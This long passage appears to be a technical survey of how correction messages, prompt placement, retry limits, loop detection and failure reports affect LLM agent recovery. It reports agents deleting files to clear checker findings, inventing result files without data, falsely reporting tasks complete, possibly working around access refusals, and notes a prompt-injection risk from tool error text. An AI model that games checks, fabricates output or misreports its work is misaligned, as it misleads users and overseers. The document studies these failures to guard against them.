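The full message in JSON, a text format with named fields, beat the original error message by 44 points with Qwen and 42 with Llama. Most of the gain came from including the legal commands. The position and failed command added little, probably because the original error message already gave the position and the prompt included the rejected plan.

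Prose worked about as well as JSON, though JSON needed somewhat fewer calls. A builder can therefore choose whichever format is easier to log and test.

The detailed message also made extra retries worthwhile. In a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight led to no more wins with the original error. With the full JSON message, it raised Llama's wins from 9 to 11 and Qwen's from 11 to 12.

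Ray and Goyal never tested a message that gave only the cause, such as "The chest is already open." That might have been enough for the model to drop the unnecessary command. The result therefore shows that listing legal commands works much better than giving no explanation, but not that it works better than stating the cause. Besides showing which commands were legal, the list also supplied the game's exact wording and revealed that the spork was in the chest.

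### Two studies where detail added less

Other experiments have found that a plain error message is nearly as good as an elaborate one. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026) studied a system that turns questions into Cypher, a query language for graph databases. When a query failed or returned nothing, one version had a language model compare the query with the database's schema (its permitted labels, relationships and properties) and write hints. Another passed on the database's own error message.

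Across 1,917 corrections with six language models, the final query returned exactly the right result 20.9% of the time with the hints and 19.9% with the raw error. On a smaller set of 214 queries, Prokopiou and colleagues ruled out that the hints improved accuracy by more than 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that builders should focus on detecting failures and triggering retries rather than on writing better feedback.

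This is good advice for their system, but it's easy to read too much into the result. The correcting model had the whole schema in its prompt in both versions, so the hints mostly repeated what it could already look up. A raw database error can also identify the fault directly, for example a call to a function that Cypher doesn't have. Prokopiou and colleagues didn't test telling the model only that the query had failed.

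A more recent system, *CypherGuard* (2026), used newer models and also got the largest contribution from execution feedback, out of five components.

Prokopiou and colleagues cite Tomczak (2026, *CYGNET*) as independent support, but that study is less clear-cut. Tomczak tested five correction prompts on 98 broken Cypher queries, with up to three attempts each. Averaged over five models, the raw database error led to a query that passed the checker 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a prose message and 89.0% for the most elaborate prompt. The prose message contained more information than the raw error. For example, when a query misspelt the label "Sample" as "Smaple", the checker suggested the correct spelling and listed the other valid labels.

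Tomczak's results support writing the correction message in plain prose rather than an elaborate structure, but they don't support replacing an informative message with the raw error. Much of the difference came from models that failed to return a readable query. With the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the prose message fixed only five more of the 98 queries than the raw error did.

Stechly and colleagues compared levels of feedback from a sound checker, with GPT-4 proposing the answers. The bare verdict said only that the answer was wrong. The "first error" message gave the first fault, such as the step at which a plan failed and the unmet precondition. In these three conditions the prompt also contained all previous attempts. In the resampling condition, GPT-4 got the original prompt every time. Each condition allowed 15 attempts at each of 100 problems:

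| Problem | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Graph colouring | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Game of 24 | 36 | 38 | not tested | 28 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback makes very little difference. That fits three of the four problems but not Blocksworld, where naming the first error led to 27 more solved instances than giving the bare verdict and 19 more than resampling. Of the four, Blocksworld also most resembles an agent's usual situation, in which actions have preconditions with familiar meanings.

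Listing all the errors never did better than giving only the first one. The differences were small, but they give no reason to report more than the first failing action.

### When a detail helps

The disagreement may arise because detail helps when it gives the model a fact it could not have inferred. The robot's posture and the location of the spork are such facts, whereas the Cypher hints mostly restated a schema the model already had.

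Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, provide a fairly direct test with newer models. They took tasks in which an agent calls software tools, replaced one correct call with a failing one, and returned different error texts. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, then continued from the same point. The table shows how often they went on to complete the turn correctly:

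| Fault | "Operation failed." | Cause | Cause and the tool to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Nonexistent resource | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 88% |

As the explanation predicts, the text mattered a great deal for the three faults outside the call but made almost no difference for the four in the call itself. A model that had sent "40 gallons" where the tool needed a number could identify the problem by rereading its call.

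Xu and Wu planted the faulty calls, however, so the models were reviewing mistakes they hadn't made. An agent may find it harder to spot a mistake based on its own false belief, because the call would be correct if the belief were true. For such errors, telling the agent the cause is probably more useful than it appears in the top half of the table.

A correction message that tells the model something true and new can still make recovery less likely if the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. The models couldn't have known about the rate limit, but telling them about it cut recovery from 59% to 5% because most of them stopped instead of trying again. In the experiment, the same call would have succeeded immediately, though stopping might have been reasonable with a real limit.

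Blocksworld doesn't quite fit either. GPT-4's prompt contained the starting position and all the rules, so it could have worked out that a block wasn't clear. But its critiques of faulty plans showed that it rarely identified unmet preconditions correctly. So what the model actually works out matters, not what follows logically from its prompt.

The model also has to be able to act on the fact it is given. If it is told "B is not clear", it can move whatever is on B. In graph colouring, if it is told that two connected points are both red, it must still find a new colour for one of them, and every choice may clash with another neighbour. In Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with the names replaced by unrelated words, the unmet precondition might be that an object has "pain", and GPT-4 apparently couldn't make much use of that information.

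A better explanation is that detail in the correction message helps when the model hasn't already worked out the information and can tell from it what to do next. This fits most of the results, but it was pieced together afterwards from studies with different models and tasks. No single experiment seems to have varied both conditions.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports similar evidence from ordinary programming. Models repaired about 77% of name errors, whose messages identify the undefined name. On the same benchmark, they repaired about 45% of assertion errors, whose messages may reveal only that the output was wrong. Undefined names are probably also easier to fix, so the messages don't explain the whole difference.

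If this explanation is right, stronger models will need less detail about mistakes they can find themselves, but they will still need facts they can get only from the environment.

### Does naming alternatives give away the answer?

A list of legal actions could help just because it contains the solution. Stechly and colleagues point out that a solver that never repeats an answer can solve any multiple-choice problem with *n* options using *n* − 1 critiques. The Blocksworld message above lists only two actions, so a program choosing at random would pick the useful one half the time.

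The TextWorld games were short enough that a player could sometimes win by guessing from the list of commands. In the spork example, one of the 12 listed commands was enough to finish the game. A program that tried the listed commands at random, without repeats, would find it within three retries 25% of the time. With the JSON message, Qwen won 27 of the 41 games it hadn't won on its first call (66%), and Llama won 22 of 43 (51%). If the other games were similar, the models chose much better than chance, but a large part of their success still came from having the list. Ray and Goyal didn't test a random player, which would have shown how large a part.

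In longer tasks, a list of legal actions reveals much less. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid. Even when the prompt listed every valid move at each step (at most four), no model solved any of the 50 puzzles within 50 moves.

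GPT-5-Thinking solved none of the puzzles even with a list of legal moves, but the list may not have caused the failure. The model had to choose one move at a time, with only the previous move as history, which may have prevented it from following a plan. When it wrote out a whole solution at once, without a list, it solved 30% of the puzzles under the best prompt.

Raman and colleagues found similar results on household tasks. They tested a version of SayCan, an earlier method that chooses only among executable actions, and gave it perfect knowledge of which actions were executable. All of its plans could run, but raters judged only 28.9% correct, compared with 42.6% for reprompting with the cause of the error. Often the action that would have fixed the problem was available, but the model gave it too low a score.

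A correction message that gives away the next step is mainly a problem when someone uses a short benchmark to predict how well the message will work on long tasks. A simple control is to run a program that picks randomly from the same list.

When the list of legal actions is long, the harness has to shorten it. Ray and Goyal kept the first 12 commands in the game's own order, which could leave out the one the model needs. It might be better to start the list with actions that would make the false precondition true, which the checker can identify from its existing rules. If clear(B) is false, for example, the checker would look for legal actions that add that fact and find "unstack A from B". This order gives the model more help than an unsorted list, and it can mislead the model if it shouldn't be picking up B at all, so it's worth keeping the other options in the message.

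### A template

For the Blocksworld error, with the goal of getting B onto C, a reasonable correction message is:

```
Not run: pick up B. The state has not changed.
Reason: B is not clear. A is on top of B.
Possible now: unstack A from B; pick up C.
Goal: B on C.
Reply with one action. If the goal is impossible, say why instead.
```

| Field | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| The rejected action, and whether anything changed | The model needs to know which step failed and which state its replacement starts from |
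| The false precondition and the fact behind it | In Blocksworld, naming the first error solved 27 more problems out of 100 than a bare verdict |
| Actions possible now | Legal commands accounted for most of the gain in the TextWorld games |
| The goal | Without it, the model may remove the fault in a way that defeats the task |
| What to reply with | Some models lose otherwise good corrections to unreadable output, and some tasks really are impossible |

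The reason given in the correction message should contain only facts that a program has checked, not a judge model's unconfirmed explanation, because a mistaken message can disrupt a run that was going well.

Explaining why a precondition failed, such as why B isn't clear, takes one more lookup, but it saves the model from having to work out the reason. Similarly, if an agent asks for a nonexistent file, the message should include the closest existing file names. Otherwise the model may replace one invented name with another, as may have happened in Chakraborty and colleagues' household experiment.

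The message must list only actions that the agent can take. Xu and Wu tested a real error message that said to log in with a terminal command, which their agents couldn't run. The agents recovered from an expired login 82% of the time when told only the cause, but 45% of the time with this message, even though they had a login tool that would have worked. GPT-6 Astra fell from 75% to 6%, mostly because it handed the problem back to the user. Generating the list from the agent's own action set avoids this, but a harness that passes on errors from other software may first have to remove instructions the agent can't follow. When Xu and Wu had a small model delete them, recovery returned to 82%.

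The message includes the goal because deleting something is often the easiest way to clear a checker's finding about it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes coding agents that received findings from an external checker, each with the location of a fault and a goal for the repair. Their repair rates rose by 43 to 48 percentage points, but agents sometimes removed a fault by deleting the whole file that a proposed change had added. Agents using Claude Sonnet did this in 29 of 125 runs when a check for such deletions was off, compared with 2 when it was on. Restating the goal may reduce these deletions, but a separate check for them is safer.

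The last line of the template should change with the kind of fault. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, who mainly study how the position of a message affects recovery, use a different sentence for each kind:

- **Temporary fault:** retry the same call.
- **Fault in the call:** call again with the corrected value.
- **Fault the agent can't fix:** stop and tell the user.

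For a temporary fault, the correction message should name the call to repeat. In Xu and Wu's rate-limit test, the agent recovered 6% of the time when told "Wait before retrying." and 88% of the time when also told to make the specific call again. The harness should also make sure the call is safe to repeat, since a payment that timed out may have gone through.

Woo and colleagues add no advice to the correction message when the right response is unclear. If a file is missing, for example, the agent may need to try another path, run another command or report the problem. The message can then give the facts and leave the choice to the model.

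## Where the message goes in the prompt and how to run the retry

After a failed action, most harnesses leave the action in the prompt, add the error message below it and query the model again. The error message should make the model less likely to repeat the action. But language models also tend to copy text from their prompts, and the prompt now includes the failed action.

### How a record of failure can cause a repeat

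Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which effect is stronger in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For each test item, Gumaan took a correct tool call and broke it in a known way, for example by dropping an argument or misspelling the tool's name. The measure is the corrective gain:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C_{\text{fail}})$$

Here *a* is the failed action, *C* is the prompt before the attempt, and *C*<sub>fail</sub> is the same prompt with the action and its error message added. π is the probability that the model writes *a* next. The record of failure makes a repeat less likely if *G* is positive, as intended, and more likely if *G* is negative.

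To separate copying from reading, Gumaan also used a prompt *C*<sub>neutral</sub>, in which the reply to the action says nothing about success or failure. The change in log-probability then splits into two terms:

$$\text{copying} = \log \pi(a \mid C_{\text{neutral}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\text{meaning} = \log \pi(a \mid C_{\text{fail}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C_{\text{neutral}})$$

−*G* is the sum of the copying term, which is the effect of having the action's text in the prompt at all, and the meaning term, which is the extra effect of the error message. In a model that learns from the error, the meaning term should be strongly negative. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the copying term was 9.91 and the meaning term was 4.00, so *G* was −13.91.

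The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −1.03 nats per token, so the record of failure made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely on average (*e*^1.03 ≈ 2.8). Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was slightly positive for tool calls, perhaps because the error messages repeated the names of the tool and its arguments. When three of the models repaired Python programs, the interpreter's error messages pushed them slightly away from the faulty code, but copying had a much stronger effect.

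A ratio can look alarmingly large when the starting probability is tiny, so Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The correct call also became more likely, though by much less, because it shares most of its text with the failed one.

If the models had always written their most likely next token, they would have made the failed call on 19% of items after the failure, compared with none before it. Almost all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call on 27% to 43% of items. The two Qwen models and Llama-3.2-1B did so on at most 3%, so the record of failure rarely changed what they would have written next.

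Rewording the error message hardly changed the chance that the model would repeat the failed call, even when the new message named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call in the error message raised that chance, and a second identical failure raised it much more. A better message may still improve what the model writes when it doesn't repeat the call, but the corrective gain doesn't measure that.

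### Remedies tested on a small agent

Gumaan then ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 simulated office tasks, such as looking up a contact or writing a file, with up to six steps per task. The model used greedy decoding, always outputting the most likely next token.

| After a failed call, the harness | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 10 of 24 |
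| Keeps both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 14 of 24 |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 8 of 24 |
| Keeps both, and bans the call in the decoder | 8% | 12% | 10 of 24 |
| Uses the description and the ban | 7% | 4% | 8 of 24 |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 8 of 24 |

Deleting the failed attempt was by far the worst option. It restores the prompt that led to the failure, and with greedy decoding the same prompt produces the same action. Resampling avoids this only if it is random enough to produce a different action.

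The description names the tool and the kind of error but leaves out the arguments, so the model can't copy the call. It removed 76% of the effect in the probability measurements. A message saying only "attempt 1 failed" did at least as well on the models that Gumaan compared, which supports the view that the copied text causes the harm.

A decoder ban stops the model from writing the failed call again. It blocks only the last token of the banned text, so the model can still write a corrected call that begins the same way. But the model may change the call without fixing the mistake. In one run, it kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The ban also requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which many commercial services don't offer. After a temporary fault, the agent should repeat the call, and the ban would prevent that.

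The model solved no more tasks with the description or the ban. It solved four more with the instruction not to repeat failed calls, although the instruction's effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation. The success figures are weak evidence of whether any of the three helps, because they come from 24 tasks and one small model. Many of the failures were unrelated to repetition, since 18% of the model's actions were prose instead of a tool call.

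### Putting the error in a new user message

Woo and colleagues studied 13 larger open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. An agent's prompt consists of messages labelled by sender, such as the user, the model or a tool. Woo and colleagues changed where the correction appears among these messages and whether the failed call and its result stay in the prompt. They compared five forms:

| Failed call and result | Where the correction goes |
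|---|---|
| Kept | No correction beyond the tool's own error |
| Kept | One sentence of guidance at the end of the tool's error |
| Removed | A note at the end of the user's earlier message |
| Kept | A note in a new user message |
| Removed | A note in a new user message |

The note contains the tool's name, its arguments and the error, followed by the same sentence telling the model to repeat the call, correct it or stop, depending on the kind of error.

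When given only the tool's own error, most of these models had the opposite problem to Gumaan's. Five of the first six repeated the call in at most 37% of the cases where repeating it was right, and Qwen3-8B never did. When a note in the user's message replaced the failed exchange, all six repeated the call in every such case. Putting guidance in the tool's error instead helped some models as much as the note did but hardly helped others. These scores measure how well a model follows guidance, not whether it can work out the right action by itself.

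Removing the failed exchange had a serious side effect in two Llama models, which then rarely or never stopped after an error they couldn't fix. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the original error, but in only 2% when the note replaced the failed exchange. It stopped every time when the exchange stayed and the note came in a new user message. With the exchange removed, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool in all 60 cases, even when the correction said "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the exchange stayed and a new user message followed it.

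Keeping the exchange and adding a new user message therefore looks like the best default, but its advantage over removing the exchange is narrow. Keeping the exchange scored 3.9 points higher across the smaller models and 5.3 points higher across the larger ones, but excluding these two Llama models removes both gains. On 90 test items built from real coding sessions, Qwen3.6-27B chose the right action 57.8% of the time with the exchange kept, 45.6% with it removed, and about 23% without any correction. The other model tested on these items, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, showed no clear difference between keeping and removing the exchange.

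The new message also creates a security risk because it puts tool output in a message that appears to come from the user. If an attacker can control the error text, the model may treat instructions in it as the user's own.

Woo and colleagues tested the new message on complete tasks by building it into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes tools fail, it raised the pass rate on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. But the scoring favours the method. After a temporary fault, an agent can pass only if it calls the failed tool at least twice, which is what the guidance recommends. After a permanent fault, it passes by calling no other tool, even though the original task remains undone.

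The message had no measurable effect (−1.1 and +0.5 points) on Loud/Quiet, which compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. Each of its 24 tasks has several turns, so a better response to one error may not change the outcome. One of its three visible faults, a missing tool, also got no guidance because the right response was unclear.

### How far the two studies conflict

Gumaan's results favour removing the failed call from the prompt, whereas Woo and colleagues' results favour keeping it. Woo and colleagues also calculated Gumaan's corrective gain for their own models and got the opposite sign. The gain averaged +0.45 nats per token for the smaller models and +0.52 for the larger ones. The record of failure made a repeat more likely in only about 12% of items.

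Model size is the obvious explanation, and Gumaan found that the effect weakens as models get larger within each family. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but that point moves to between 20 and 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan rightly doesn't treat the 38 billion figure as a forecast.

The test items may also explain part of the difference. Gumaan's failed calls contained planted mistakes, so their probability started low and had more room to rise. In Woo and colleagues' tests with temporary faults, the failed call was the right one for the request, so its probability was probably high from the start and had little room to rise.

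The studies also score different things. A prompt that makes the agent less likely to repeat a call always scores better on Gumaan's measure, but it scores worse on Woo and colleagues' measure when repeating the call is right. When Woo and colleagues removed the failed exchange, their note still listed the call's arguments. They didn't test Gumaan's remedy, which was a description without the arguments, or try deleting the attempt without leaving a note.

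For a model with at least 3 billion parameters, I would keep the failed exchange and put the correction in a new user message. For a model under 2 billion, I would replace the failed call with a description and therefore drop the rejected action from the template in the previous section. A builder can check either choice by counting how often the model repeats a failed action with each method.

Neither study tested a frontier model. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) come closer in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where they had models keep a running total over many turns. They planted wrong totals in the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as they planted more errors, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

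*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar tendency in seven open models on difficult multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained wrong answers, more than 75% of the models' errors repeated one of those answers. Some repeats would happen by chance because each question has few wrong options.

Neither experiment included an error message from an environment, but together they suggest that copying is a weakness of models that answer without reasoning, whatever their size. Frontier agents usually reason first. In Xu and Wu's tests, recent OpenAI models fixed most faulty calls even when the error message was just "Operation failed." and the faulty call was still in the prompt. So copying is probably a minor problem for frontier models. It is unclear whether they benefit from a new user message.

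### The retry procedure

The loop from the first section can now handle actions that fail while running as well as those the checker rejects:

```
tries = 0
while tries <= limit:
    a = next action from the model
    result = check(a), then run(a) if it passes
    if result is a success: return result
    log (a, result)
    if a may have taken effect:
        find out before sending it again, or ask a person
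    kind = classify(result)
    if kind is final, or a loop continues after a warning:
        leave the loop
    add the correction message for this kind to the prompt
    tries = tries + 1
write a failure report from the log
```

The `classify` step sorts errors into the kinds that Woo and colleagues use:

| Kind | Typical signs | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A dropped connection, "Too Many Requests" | Waits, then repeats the call if that is safe |
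| Fixable | An empty required field, a false precondition | Asks the model for a corrected action |
| Final | "Permission denied", "Forbidden" | Stops and tells the user |
| Unclear | A missing file, a command that ends with an error code | Gives the facts without advice |

A false precondition is fixable if some other action can make it true. Repeating the failed action in an unchanged state gives the same result, so the false precondition isn't transient unless the state changes by itself, for example when a lift arrives a minute later.

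Guessing the kind of fault from the error's wording is unreliable. Woo and colleagues' software checks for signs of a permanent fault before signs of a temporary one, since mistaking a permanent fault for a temporary one leads to pointless retries. On ToolMaze's visible errors, it gave the right guidance for 29.8%, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. A version given the exact kind of each fault had a pass rate 17 to 19 percentage points higher. The program that ran the tool often has access to the reason the call failed, so it should include the kind of fault with the error.

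### Retry limits

*LLM-based Robot Task Planning with Exceptional Handling for General Purpose Service Robots* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early service robot with the simplest kind of retry limit. If the model proposed an action outside the robot's eight basic actions, the harness added a fixed reminder and asked again. After five exceptions in a row, the robot gave up on the command.

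For most agents, I would start with two or three retries per action. Gumaan's models became more likely to repeat a call each time it failed in the same way, and in Ray and Goyal's text games, four extra calls brought no improvement when the error message was uninformative. The next section calculates how much each further attempt can add.

The whole task needs a limit too, because an agent can fail at one action, try something else and return to the first. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points to the limits in common agent frameworks, such as `max_iterations` in LangChain and `max_turns` in the OpenAI Agents SDK. Retry limits at different levels multiply. If the harness allows five retries and the network software beneath it resends each request up to three times, one action can lead to 24 requests (six attempts, each sent up to four times).

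### Detecting loops

A step limit eventually ends a loop, but only after the agent has used up its remaining steps. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that catches loops sooner. It turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short code, keeps the last 20 codes and looks for repeats, which catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. The developers added this check after seeing agents try to read the same nonexistent file over and over.

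A harness that compares only the calls also flags an agent that is checking whether a long job has finished. *DeLoop* (2026) avoids this by counting a step as a repeat only if the observation is also the same. In the kitchen example, the first "go to cabinet 1" succeeds and the second gets "Nothing happens." The third gets the same reply as the second, so it is the first repeat under this rule. The harness should remove timestamps and request numbers before comparing observations, or every failure will look new.

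*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests also checking whether the agent's state has stayed the same for several steps. This can catch an agent that tries slightly different versions of one bad action. But if the harness checks only the environment, it will also flag an agent reading ten files to find a bug, so the test suits tasks in which every useful step changes the environment.

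When the harness detects a loop, it can warn the model once before stopping the run. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetics software, the model sometimes repeated a tool call when it should have finished. A message that made it write a summary ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. Getting a model to finish is easier than getting it to find a new approach to an unfinished task.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares recovery from invalid actions with recovery from loops and stalls. Its system asks the agent to correct an invalid action, but responds to a loop or stall with advice drawn from earlier recoveries. It fixed 92.6% of invalid actions but only 64.0% of loops and stalls, and in long coding tasks it fixed only 34.0% of loops and stalls. The rates for the two kinds of error aren't fully comparable, because an invalid action counts as fixed when the environment accepts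 the replacement, while a model judges recovery from a loop or stall over the next ten steps.

Some agents also recover without help. Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs just as their system was about to give advice, then continued each with and without it. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the runs with advice and 33.5% of those without.

False alarms can do more harm than the loops themselves. In one online shopping task, a simpler monitor warned the agent that the page hadn't changed, although the agent had just selected the right product options. The agent left the page, lost its selections and bought the product without them. When Ji and colleagues removed their own system's check of whether the agent needed help, the average score on these shopping tasks fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent scored with no help.

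### Actions with side effects

When a payment request times out, the harness can't tell whether the payment went through, so it must not simply send the request again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in a simulated business environment with such faults.

If the action had already happened and only the confirmation was lost, the stronger models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. They duplicated it in 56% of cases if the original request was still on its way, because they checked, saw no charge and sent a second request before the first one went through.

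Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check returns the same result as it would if the request had been lost. An agent that always completes the task after a request is lost must resend it at some point. If the delay is long enough, the agent will also resend a request that was only delayed, causing a duplicate. Waiting before the check works only if the builder knows the longest possible delay.

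The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request. The service carries out the request at most once per key and returns the original result if the key arrives again. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% of cases to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it. The harness should therefore create the key itself and reuse it for every attempt at the same action.

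*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the type of action, its content and a time window. A retry that falls into the next window gets a new key and can duplicate the action. Storing a random key with the intended action avoids this and also lets a user make two identical payments on purpose.

If the service doesn't accept keys, the harness can check whether the action took effect and ask a person when the result is uncertain. In Li's tests, agents that had no way to check asked the simulated operator on their own. The stronger models did so 87% of the time, and they caused fewer duplicates (13%) than when they could check (28% to 31%). The check couldn't detect delayed requests, so it gave them false confidence.

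Automatic retries that the harness runs without telling the model are especially risky. When Li's harness resent failed requests this way, the share of tasks completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. Such retries are fine for reading data, but the builder should turn them off for requests that change the environment, unless the request carries a key.

### Stopping and reporting failure

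An agent that can't complete its task may invent a result. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required it to fetch data, write a result file and run tests. In one condition, the data service refused access without a token, which the agent didn't have. Without the added user message, the agent wrote a result file in 5 of 12 runs, although it had no data. With the message, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs, and never wrote a result file. The sample is small, but inventing data is serious enough that a builder should test for it.

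After a refusal like this one, the harness should end the attempt rather than ask for alternatives, because a persistent agent might look for a way around the restriction. When an ordinary action runs out of retries, the agent can still try a different route to the goal if the task has budget left.

When nothing valid remains, the user needs an accurate report. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends listing what the agent finished, why it stopped and what would let it continue, and saving the state so that the task can resume. Li's experiments suggest adding any action whose outcome is unknown. For the kitchen robot, the report might look like this:

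```
Not finished: put a cool apple in the microwave.
Done: took apple 1 from table 1.
Stopped because: fridge 1 is locked (3 attempts).
Outcome unknown: none.
Needed to continue: someone to unlock fridge 1.
State now: robot at fridge 1, holding apple 1.
```

The harness should fill in these fields from its log and a new check of the environment, because the agent's account may be wrong. Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action.

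## How often reprompting corrects plans

A correction loop gives the model several attempts at the same plan, and extra attempts raise the success rate even if the correction messages are useless. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each of four attempts independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. In practice, a model's later plans tend to resemble its first, so a retry after a failure is less likely to succeed. If the first attempt succeeds 30% of the time and each later one only 15%, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.85³, or 57%.

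If a reprompting loop raises success from 30% to 57% in four attempts, the whole gain may come from the extra attempts, so the fair comparison is with resampling. Resampling also needs the checker, to pick out a valid plan from the four.

### Why later attempts succeed less often

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, attributes the drop to the failed attempt that stays in the prompt. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ and every later one with a lower probability *p*₁, so the chance of success within *k* attempts is

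$$1 - (1 - p_0)(1 - p_1)^{k-1}$$

Yang fits this formula to published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Verdent solved 76.1% of the problems in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula matches the results if each later attempt succeeds 11.3% of the time, but Yang calculated that rate from the 81.2%, so the match is not evidence for the formula.

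Differences in difficulty between tasks could instead explain much of Verdent's shortfall. Two other coding agents started every attempt afresh, with no failed attempt in the prompt, and fell even further short of the success rate predicted if attempts were independent. USEagent, for example, solved 33.2% of problems in one attempt and 49.5% within five, although the prediction was 86.7%. Yang attributes these two agents' shortfalls to differences in task difficulty.

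Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task in one half of a set and can't solve any in the other half. Its first attempts succeed 30% of the time, but four independent attempts at each task solve only 49% of the tasks. Second attempts succeed on only 17% of the tasks that failed once, because the model can't solve most of those tasks, not because the prompt has made it worse.

If single attempts succeed at an average rate of *p*, the success rate of *k* independent attempts is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, because differences in difficulty between problems can only lower the success rate of resampling. This ceiling gives a rough test for studies without a resampling condition. If a reprompting loop beats it, something other than extra attempts must have helped. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because real resampling usually falls well below the ceiling. For example, when Stechly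 and colleagues drew 15 plans from GPT-4 for each of 100 Blocksworld problems, 68 problems had a valid plan, while the ceiling was over 99% based on a single-attempt rate of about 40%.

### GPT-4 with a plan validator

One of the first measurements of a correction loop comes from Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote a plan, VAL checked it, and the harness returned any errors to GPT-4, for up to 15 rounds. They tested the loop on 50 problems from each of three domains:

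| Domain | Solved in one attempt, all problems | Failed problems later solved in the loop | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34.3% | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.68 |
| Logistics (moving packages by truck and plane) | 14% | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.31 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

GPT-4 had already failed all 50 problems in each domain once, so the 82% is the share of failures that the loop corrected. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) later reported that performance improved to 82%, which understates the result. If the 50 problems are typical of GPT-4's failures in each domain, GPT-4 would solve about 88% of all Blocksworld problems, 74% of Logistics problems and 14% of Mystery Blocksworld problems with the loop.

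In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The rules stay the same, so the new names make no difference to a conventional planning program, and VAL's reports are just as accurate. The drop must therefore come from GPT-4. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it relied on patterns connected with familiar words rather than on reasoning from the rules. A model told that the hand isn't empty can guess from the words that it should put something down, but a model told that "harmony" is false has to work through the rules to find an action that restores it.

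This weakness of GPT-4 was not a permanent limit of language models. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld problems in one attempt, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names.

In another early loop, from *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (2023), the verifier could return an invalid prefix, meaning a series of opening steps that no continuation can turn into a valid plan. Each prefix rules out every plan that begins with it, not only the plan being checked.

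### Several checkers at once

VAL checks all the rules of Blocksworld, but a travel plan has to meet many unrelated requirements, such as a budget, flight times and a hotel's minimum stay. In a design called LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes plans and separate checkers, called critics, each test one kind of requirement. The system returns a plan only if every critic accepts it. If the critics are sound and cover every requirement, the system never returns an invalid plan, though it may return no plan.

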